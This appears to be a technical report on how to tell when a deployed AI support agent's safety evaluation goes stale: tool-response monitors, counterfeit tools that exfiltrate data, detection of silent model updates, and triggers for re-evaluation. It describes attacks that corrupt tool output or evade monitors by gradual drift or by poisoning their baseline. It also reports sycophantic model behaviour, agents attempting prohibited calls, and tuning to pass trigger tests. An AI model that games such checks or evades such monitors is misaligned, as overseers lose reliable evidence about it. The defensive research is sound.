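An agent's own traffic includes customer inputs that hand-picked probes may miss. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested SHIELD, a monitor for such traffic, on simulated servers that respond correctly for a number of calls and then begin to corrupt their responses without changing any tool definitions. SHIELD learns what normal responses look like before the corruption starts. It then flags missing or emptied fields, unusual numbers of records and values far outside the earlier range, and blocks responses that look suspicious enough. A language model can also check whether a response is plausible, but the main results come from the simpler rules.

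SHIELD reduced the success rate of attacks across six models from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent. Among attacks on data quality, it helped least when the server returned genuine data about the wrong entity, as in the Northgate example. The success rate of that attack fell only from 90.6 to 74.0 per cent, because a real record of the wrong customer does not look unusual. SHIELD also helped little with code repositories, where the rate fell from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent, because their responses are so large and varied that an odd one is harder to spot.

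SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of normal responses. If the support agent makes five tool calls for each of its 2,000 monthly requests, that comes to about 770 false alarms a month, too many for a person to investigate. The company would do better to track the share of flagged responses from week to week and send extra probes when that share jumps.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that an attacker could change the responses so slowly that no single step looks unusual, or could start immediately and corrupt the responses from which the monitor learns. The company is partly protected against both because it can use the responses from its 300 test runs as a fixed baseline, whereas SHIELD had to learn from the early part of sessions limited to 15 tool calls. A larger baseline should also produce fewer false alarms, although nobody appears to have tested this. All the tasks in the study involved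 reading data, so the results don't show how well such a monitor protects tools that write data.

Monitors built to catch attackers may also ignore changes that matter to an evaluation. *MCPShield* (2026) uses a language model to score how far a server's behaviour has drifted, based on signals such as new network addresses, shifts in output and bursts of errors. The model is instructed not to treat changes alone as malicious, and to give high scores only to behaviour that is risky or conflicts with the tool's description. That is reasonable for security, but the company also needs to know about legitimate bug fixes, so it should keep the underlying signals as well as the score.

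### Correct answers from unsafe code

Some harmful changes never appear in a tool's responses. A ticketing service could file every ticket correctly and also send a copy of the text to an outside address. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an implementation a functional counterfeit and proves that nobody can detect one from its answers alone. If two runs have the same request and the same correct answer, but one has a forbidden side effect, anyone who sees only the request and the answer has the same information in both cases. When the two cases are equally likely, no method can tell which is which more than half the time, and extra probes don't help as long as the answers keep matching.

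The researchers modelled their test on a real incident, in which someone copied an OpenAI tool for removing personal information from text and added code that stole data. In the test, agents running 20 model releases chose among three implementations of a task, such as redacting a document or extracting an archive. All three gave the same result, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agents ran that implementation in 167 of 1,500 trials and completed the task correctly in all 167.

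That 11 per cent depends heavily on the set-up, so it is not an estimate of how often agents run harmful code in practice. In 162 of the 167 cases, the counterfeit was the first option on the list. Seven of the releases never ran the counterfeit when they had alternatives, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only option. The support agent is in a worse position, since it has only one ticketing service and can't read that service's code.

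Xu and colleagues detected the side effects by recording what the code did inside an isolated environment, including its network traffic and the files it touched. The company can do the same for any MCP server it runs itself. For a hosted service, it can inspect only what the service lets it see. After each round of probes, it can check whether test repositories are still private, whether tickets have gained unexpected links and whether any other test record has changed. These checks would catch a handler that reports success while creating a public repository, but not a supplier that copies customers' messages to another company, because that leaves no trace in the test account. The company has to rely on its contract and on audits of the supplier to guard against such copying, and it can reduce the possible harm by sending the service less data.

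## Detecting changes in the hosted model

The support agent's model is harder to check than its tools. The company has no definition to hash, and the same request can produce different text each time, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The company sees only the model name it sends with each request, the model name that comes back and the text of the answers.

### What can change behind one name

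A provider can alter any of these components and keep the model's public name:

| Component | What it is | A typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | The provider trains the model further (fine-tuning) or substitutes another model |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | The provider cuts 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory (quantization) |
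| System prompt | Hidden instructions placed before the user's text | New instructions make the model chattier or more cautious |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block requests or answers | A stricter filter blocks requests that used to pass |
| Routing | The rules that choose a server or model variant for each request | A busy service sends some requests to a lighter variant |
| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model | New chips round numbers differently |

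Abraham and Bucknall add several others, including how much computation the model may use for an answer. Some of these changes are public. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in ChatGPT, and the model kept its name.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a different model, and a snapshot is an identifier meant to refer to one fixed version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A deployer who tested an agent on it and never changed the code would have ended up with a very different model.

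A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias that can change. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers without dates for fixed snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to "the chat-latest snapshot" on 6 August 2026, but "chat-latest" is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the alias again on 7 October and recommended its GPT-6 models for production use instead. Deployers therefore have to read the provider's documentation for each name.

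The support agent uses a dated snapshot, which is the right choice, but the provider may guarantee only that the weights stay the same. It can still change the filters or the serving software. The setup also depends on who runs the model. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b at a reduced precision called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

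A host can redirect even a versioned name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Together AI's public changelog, which shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. Hosts also retire the same snapshot on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

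### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much providers disclose about such changes. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. The Scorecard rates the nine providers on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, using public documentation and standard API access. The providers averaged 16.4, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The total matters less than where the points ran out:

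| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned identifiers | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that callers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot it tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 |

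OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated snapshots that developers call, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic partly avoids this problem. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, some of them without safeguards.

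The last row would stay at zero even if every name matched, because the provider writes the name returned with each answer. Getting the same name back in all 300 of the support agent's runs establishes only that the label stayed the same.

The host Replicate offers stronger identification. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so a deployer who records the hash can request the identical package a year later. The deployer must still trust Replicate to run the package that matches the hash. Removing the need for that trust would probably take special hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can give evidence of what they ran, but providers would have to adopt them.

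Independent testing could fill part of the gap, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict it. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using the service to build competing products, in terms that could extend to benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. A company that checks whether its own support agent still works faces much less risk than a rival laboratory, but it should get written permission for its monitoring before it signs the contract, particularly if it wants to publish the results.

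One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The Scorecard also measures only public disclosure. A provider may keep careful internal records or give a large customer more information under contract.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had therefore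 covered the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again.

Before launch, OpenAI's evaluations of the update looked good and a trial group of users liked the model, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

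The account concerns ChatGPT. For developers, the effect depended on which model identifier they called. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on the day of the release that the update had not reached the API, the interface through which programs call a model. A day later, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the API alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" continued to point to ChatGPT's newest model. It is unclear from these reports whether callers of the alias received the sycophantic version before the rollback. There is no sign that it reached the dated GPT-4o snapshots. Willison's *27th March 2025* (2025) noted that OpenAI had updated the same alias in March, weeks before it planned to offer the improvements in a dated model.

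### Faults that pinning could not prevent

Anthropic's quality problems in August and September 2025 are more worrying for a deployer who has pinned everything. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident report, describes one fault that degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them from 29 August. A second fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company had also investigated complaints about Opus 4.1. It attributed the problems to bugs and denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand.

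The technical account that followed listed three faults, which The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises. The system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and picked lower-quality responses too often. Chauvin and colleagues note that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the worst point. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. It runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes consistent service harder, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

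The incident report lists the API among the affected services and identifies models by family rather than by snapshot. Pinning a dated snapshot would probably not have helped, because the faults were in the systems around the model. A company that ran its 300 tests in July and pinned the model would have had a different agent for some of August, even though the model's name stayed the same.

### Log-probability tracking

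The crudest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could identify at most their family and developer. They answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time, and a one-line system prompt could make a model claim to come from another developer. Better methods compare large numbers of answers statistically or use information beyond the text itself.

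A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each one, it calculates a probability for every token it knows. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. A log probability of −0.7 means that the token had about a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Evaluators can use log probabilities to detect small shifts that may not change the text, such as a token's probability falling from 50 to 48 per cent.

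They also fluctuate when nothing has changed, partly because a server handles many requests together and the mix affects the rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with log probabilities. Repeat this to get *N* samples from the reference period and *N* from the current one.
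2. For each token *i* that appears, average its log probability in each period, which gives *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ.
3. Compute the mean absolute difference, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, over the *n* tokens.
4. Shuffle the samples between the two periods many times and recompute *S*. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, by making 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, using methods such as fine-tuning, adding random noise and deleting weights. They scored each detection method by the chance that a changed model would produce a larger *S* than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. Tracking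 a model with one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, about a thousandth of the cost of comparing longer texts.

The same researchers then watched 189 live endpoints from ten providers, mostly in the second half of 2025. They flagged 37 probable changes over a combined 42.8 years of observation, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

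They found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, one of them the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". This is mild evidence that OpenAI's snapshots stay unchanged. By the rule of three, finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still consistent with up to about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, even if changes affect endpoints independently.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also restrict access further, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. This raises the cost of a method that needs only one output token.

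### Border inputs

When an API returns only text, a deployer can look for requests on which the model is almost exactly undecided. Chauvin and colleagues call these border inputs. They work because of temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If two tokens lead all the others and their scores differ by *g*, the model picks the first with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the two are tied, so *g* = 0 and *p* is 50 per cent, and then an update moves *g* to 0.01. At *T* = 1, *p* becomes 50.25 per cent, and it would take hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At *T* = 0.001, it becomes 99.995 per cent, so a token that used to appear half the time now appears every time. If the first token had started well ahead, the model would have picked it every time before and after, and the update would be invisible. The paper proves the general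 version: as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change grows without limit for tied tokens and falls to nothing otherwise.

Exact ties should be rare, but limited precision and server noise make them fairly common. To find them, the researchers send many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such inputs. At each later check, they send each input three times and measure how much the mix of answers has changed.

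Three answers are a small sample for a single input. If the model is unchanged and its two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Border inputs still scored 0.87 when the only change to the model was a single step of fine-tuning.

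The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The endpoints were mostly cheap because the study excluded expensive ones. Models that reason before they answer are harder to test. If the API shows the reasoning, the method can use its first word, but the method failed on two endpoints where the reasoning was hidden. This could rule it out for the support agent, whose model may well hide its reasoning too.

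In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's swap of the Mistral model. They counted a change only if the answers were stable for four days and then different for another four. A deployer who copied that rule would have fewer false alarms but miss a fault that lasted only a weekend.

### Fingerprints of whole answers

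Another approach is to collect many answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare the collections. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formulated this as a statistical problem, and later studies use its test as a baseline. The test is weak at detecting subtle changes. When Cai and colleagues applied it to small models that a provider might replace with quantized versions, it detected the substitution less than a fifth of the time.

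Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a continuous version called Stability Monitor. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests with answers of a few tokens. Software converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. For each prompt, the monitor compares the old answers *X* with the new answers *Y* by their energy distance:

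*E* = 2·(average distance between an *X* and a *Y*) − (average distance between two *X*s) − (average distance between two *Y*s)

If the model has not changed, an old answer is on average as far from a new one as from another old one, so *E* is close to zero. The monitor adds up *E* over the prompts, then shuffles the answers, as in log-probability tracking, to test whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

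A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would raise about 438 a year if run hourly. Stability Monitor uses a method that limits false alarms however often the check is run. It accumulates evidence from one fingerprint to the next and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

In controlled tests, the first fingerprint after each change detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a cut from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. On live services, the Kimi K2 model was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer, during part of November 2025. At the host DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint differed from the one before. Checking whether such an endpoint has changed is hardly useful, and any evaluation result from it is an average over several systems.

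After each alarm, Stability Monitor takes the newest fingerprint as its baseline. The support agent's owner should keep comparing new fingerprints with the one from the day of the 300 runs, because the agent's 1 per cent limit applies to the model used in those runs.

### The rank-based uniformity test

If the model is open-weight, a deployer can compare the hosted version with a genuine copy on its own hardware. The test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, does this in four steps:

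1. Take 100 ordinary prompts. Get one answer to each from the API and 100 from the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its words are to the local copy.
3. Find where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should be if the models are the same, because the API's answer is then just one more draw from the same source. If the ranks bunch up, the models differ.

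The prompts look like normal traffic, and each goes to the API only once. This makes it harder for a dishonest provider to spot the test and, as Cai and colleagues warn, send its prompts to the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a provider that diverts only some requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's detection rate over diverted shares from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions, so the test can barely detect 8-bit quantization. In trials on live services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita at least 96 per cent of the time.

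An older test flagged Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, but only because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. The rank-based test flagged it in 19 per cent of trials.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access it needs | Cost | Smallest change detected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One request an hour, $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning | Most APIs don't offer them |
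| Border inputs | Text, temperature zero | 15 requests per check, $2.20 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | Fails if reasoning is hidden |
| Output fingerprints | Text | 800 short requests per fingerprint | 8-bit precision at once; a small temperature change after 18 fingerprints | Many requests; unstable hosts set it off constantly |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus a local copy of the model | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers | 4-bit precision, though not reliably | Open-weight models only; nearly blind to 8-bit precision |

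The sensitivities are not strictly comparable, because each study made its own changes, nearly always to models much smaller than those used in commercial agents.

If the API returns log probabilities, they are almost always the best starting point. If it doesn't, border inputs are the next option, and searching for them takes an afternoon. A deployer whose model hides its reasoning has to rely on fingerprints, probably taken daily or weekly. The rank-based test suits someone who buys access to an open-weight model and suspects the host of serving a lower-quality version to save money. It makes sense to combine a cheap hourly check with a weekly fingerprint, because the hourly check detects changes quickly and the fingerprint gives a better estimate of their size.

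All of these methods need a reference. The company can create one later only for the rank-based test, using the downloaded weights, so it should collect the references for the other methods on the day of the 300 runs. The monitoring requests should use the same endpoint, account and region as the agent, or they may reach different servers.

### A different model may be just as safe

These detectors respond to any systematic difference, and many differences have nothing to do with safety. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study looks like a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, because the probabilities stayed the same. An alarm doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, and none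 of the detection studies measured whether an agent took more prohibited actions after one. Abraham and Bucknall also separate general drift from a measured change in refusals or dangerous capabilities in their proposed triggers for re-evaluation.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A general detector can stay silent while safety gets worse, for at least three reasons.

Some changes affect only certain requests. Fine-tuning usually shifts all of a model's weights slightly, so the prompt "x" can reveal it. But a safety filter is a separate program, and loosening it doesn't change the answer to "x". The prompt would also miss a change that affects only long conversations with many tool definitions, which are the support agent's usual input.

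Monitoring can also miss faults that affect only some requests. If a routing error affects 1 per cent of requests, 15 monitoring requests have an 86 per cent chance of all missing it. A fingerprint of 800 requests would include about eight affected answers, but they would be mixed with 792 normal ones.

The harmful behaviour may also be too rare to noticeably change an average. The support agent's limit is 1 per cent of runs. If an update raised the true rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the agent would exceed that limit, but at least 98 per cent of runs would be unchanged.

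The company can narrow this gap by testing the model again at points where the agent tried to break the rule. For example, it can save the conversation up to each of the 20 attempts that the database refused during the 300 runs, send each one to the model ten times, and count how often the model tries the prohibited call. That takes 200 requests, and no tool has to run. The company needs to do this first on the day of the test to get a baseline. Because the model misbehaved in all 20 of these conversations, a repeat will tend to look better even if the model is unchanged. If the model attempts the call a third of the time at each of these points, repeating each conversation once would produce about 7 attempts, down from the original 20. With a proper baseline, a rise from a third to two-thirds would be direct evidence that the model had become more willing to break the rule, at least in situations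 like those 20.

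## Setting the triggers for re-evaluation

When a check raises an alarm, someone at the company has to decide whether the 300 runs still count as evidence. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the company to repeat all or part of the evaluation. Without one, the decision tends to fall to people who want to keep the agent running. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with outside reviews of AI developers. A developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so mostly when it expects good results.

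A detected change, a measured shift in behaviour, an incident or the passage of time can trigger a re-evaluation. The company needs all four triggers because any one of them alone would miss some cases.

### A detected change

When a detected change triggers re-evaluation, the company can retest before anything has gone wrong, and it knows where to look. But the company has to notice the change, and someone has to judge whether it matters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that such triggers leave room for interpretation, and that adjustments that look minor can add up to a large shift between assessments.

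A trigger that fires only when a tool's definition changes will miss a change to the handler behind it. This can happen with MCP apps in ChatGPT. When a developer submits an app for publication, the tool list is locked but calls still go to the live server, according to *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. ChatGPT also keeps using a saved copy of an approved app's tool definitions. Administrators can refresh the copy themselves, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, but a forum reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification* says they aren't alerted when an app needs review.

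Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to reduce the room for interpretation. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how much it depends on them. A table then gives the default response to a change:

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person reviews the evidence | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Relevant | Nothing | A person reviews the evidence | Retest |
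| Peripheral | Nothing | Nothing | A person reviews the evidence |

"Retest" means the old result can support the existing deployment until a stated deadline, but can't justify giving the agent more authority. Nobody has validated this proposed scheme, and it is weak for hosted tools because the operator chooses the version number. GitHub's move from release 1.4 back to 1.3 would look minor, yet it made new repositories public by default. The company should judge the size of a change by what it lets the agent do.

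Srivastava also acknowledges that the table does not account for small changes adding up, and recommends a separate limit on them. The company could repeat the whole evaluation after, say, five accepted changes, however harmless each one looked. This could also catch updates that are unsafe only in combination.

### A measured shift in behaviour

A shift in the agent's behaviour can reveal a change that the company had no way to see, such as new routing at the model provider, or a change in what customers ask for. The main weakness of using this as a trigger is that the behaviour has to shift before the company re-evaluates the agent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's plan to reassess its models when it sees a meaningful gain in capability, because by then the gain may be too large for the existing safeguards.

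The measurement can also change when the agent hasn't. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews between March and August 2026. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. After adjusting for who had done the scoring, the researchers found that the agent was improving by about 0.1 standard deviations a month, but the new reviewer's lower scores had kept the raw average flat. A language model that grades runs can cause the same problem when its version changes. The support agent's grader is a script, so the company avoids this as long as it doesn't change the script.

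Triggers for re-evaluation should track safety separately from overall performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time. It treats any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. For the support agent, this means setting the trigger on prohibited actions and attempts at them, since these could get worse while a general quality score went up. The company can check for them by replaying its 20 saved conversations.

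### An incident

A confirmed prohibited action can expose a failure that no check was designed to detect. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the review may start only after the harm. The company may also never hear of the incident. Zhang and Esposito used support tickets as a second source of evidence about Zara, but caution that only some people who experience a failure report it. A customer probably won't know if the agent disclosed their settings to a stranger.

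The first incident should trigger a re-evaluation, even though it doesn't contradict the company's 1 per cent limit. That limit allows for 20 prohibited actions a month on average, and the company would have to see about 29 in one month before chance became an unlikely explanation, at the usual 5 per cent level. A single incident is weak evidence about the rate, but it shows a route to harm that the company can close and then test.

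Refused calls give earlier warning, because a sharp rise above their normal level would be a reason to retest before any customer record had changed. The database refused an attempt in 20 of the 300 test runs, which would be about 133 of the 2,000 monthly requests. That estimate is rough, so the company should set the normal level from the first few weeks in service.

### Elapsed time

A re-evaluation on a fixed date needs no detector and no one's judgement. It is the only one of the four triggers that still works when a change has gone undetected. The main difficulty is choosing the interval.

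Zhang and Esposito come closest to measuring this. Zara's developers changed the production agent three times during the study, but its scores moved about as much between those updates as across them. The largest change came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent update. The data couldn't establish whether the vendor had changed the model it served under the same name, someone had changed a setting without logging it, or the candidates were different.

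To estimate how long a result stays informative, they let the uncertainty grow each week until it is as large as a change that would matter:

*s* = (*D*² − *P*)/*q*

Here *s* is the number of weeks, *D* is the size of the change that matters, *P* is the variance (squared uncertainty) right after an evaluation, and *q* is the variance each further week adds. For Zara, *D* was 0.20 standard deviations, the effect of the largest update, and *q* was 0.086², or about 0.0074. The published forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003. So *s* is 0.037/0.0074, or five weeks.

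The five-week estimate is very loose, with a 95 per cent range of 1 to 21 weeks. Nearly all the unexplained movement came from the single step in May, so Zara's evidence didn't really go out of date at a steady rate. The scores also measured interview quality, not prohibited actions. Five weeks is therefore only a reasonable first guess for an agent with several hosted parts. Srivastava's default limits an authorisation to 90 days for the highest-priority systems and a year for the lowest, but those figures aren't based on data.

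A company that knows its costs can do a little better. When sampling error is small compared with drift, Zhang and Esposito's model gives a best interval between evaluations of √(2*c*/(*κq*)), where *c* is the cost of one evaluation and *κ* is the cost of being uncertain. The best interval therefore doubles if an evaluation costs four times as much, and halves if the agent drifts four times as fast.

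Testing only on fixed dates misses changes that happen between them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes quarterly assessments of continuously changing systems as "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Fixed dates can also give the party under review time to prepare, which is why some industries use unannounced inspections. The company can get the same benefit by varying its test dates and not telling its suppliers when they are.

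### What 89 days of registry records show about rechecking

It is tempting to calculate an interval from a published rate of change. Bharti shows how badly this can go wrong. The study reconstructed 120 observations of the public MCP registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers, and compared a hash of each server's record from one observation to the next. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of the records changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives

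1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

But when Bharti followed groups of servers, only 11.9 per cent had changed after 30 days. After 89 days, 19.1 per cent had changed, compared with a predicted 73.1 per cent.

Compounding would be correct if every server were equally likely to change each day. Suppose instead that one server in a registry of 100 changes every day and the others never do. The daily rate is 1 per cent, so compounding predicts that 26 servers will have changed within a month, when only one will have. The real registry was uneven in the same way, though less extreme. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti followed for long enough never changed, while the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

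Rechecking only the servers that change most often missed most of the later description changes in a test by Bharti, who ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and then looked at which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5 per cent caught only about 20 per cent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed. An earlier change made another one 4.8 times as likely, but in the 44-day version only 5 per cent of servers had any earlier description change, so the top 5 per cent already included nearly all of them. About half of the servers whose descriptions changed had joined the registry after the ranking, so no ranking could have included them. Counting those, the method caught only around 10 per cent.

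Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. The hash check catches changes quickly and requires only about 39 rechecks a day. The sweep covers new servers and anything else the hash check missed. A weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630.

Data from Bharti's own commercial scanner support the hash check. Of 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that their publishers had since replaced. Only 13 of those had passed their expiry date, so relying on expiry dates alone would have left almost all of them in place. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry, so a deployer should also check that its monitoring reads current data.

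These figures describe the registry's short summaries of servers, not live tools, so the support agent's owner can't use them to decide how often to retest a handler. The reasoning about uneven change still applies. An average rate from thousands of servers is a poor guide to three particular services, and a service that has shown no changes for months still needs checking. With only three services, the company can check them all.

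### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall combine detected changes and measured shifts in a proposal for AI providers. It attaches a different duty to each kind of evidence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift past a threshold on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
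| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, routing, tool access or the computation allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The thresholds are only illustrations. Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much.

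The proposal would help the support agent's owner mainly through the component trigger, which would require providers to announce many changes they now make silently. It would be too weak as the owner's own policy. A provider that adds a safety filter would have to disclose the change but wouldn't have to test it unless a benchmark score also changed, and the provider's benchmarks won't include the support agent's tools. The owner should run at least a short test whenever the provider discloses a component change, and should look for the cause whenever a drift alarm goes off.

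Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may optimise for the tests that set off a trigger while their models drift in other ways. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce the problem but not remove it. The company can create the same problem itself if its engineers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until the 20 saved conversations pass, because those conversations then stop being a good warning. It should keep some of them from the people who tune the agent.

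### The worst effect a tool permits

During a retest, the agent is either stopped or running on weaker evidence. How much weaker evidence the company can accept depends on what the changed tool could do in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five levels by whether a mistake can be undone. The lowest level is for calls that only read. The next two are for changes that the person or system in charge can undo, either exactly or with a small, acceptable difference. The top level includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Unclassified tools also go in the top level.

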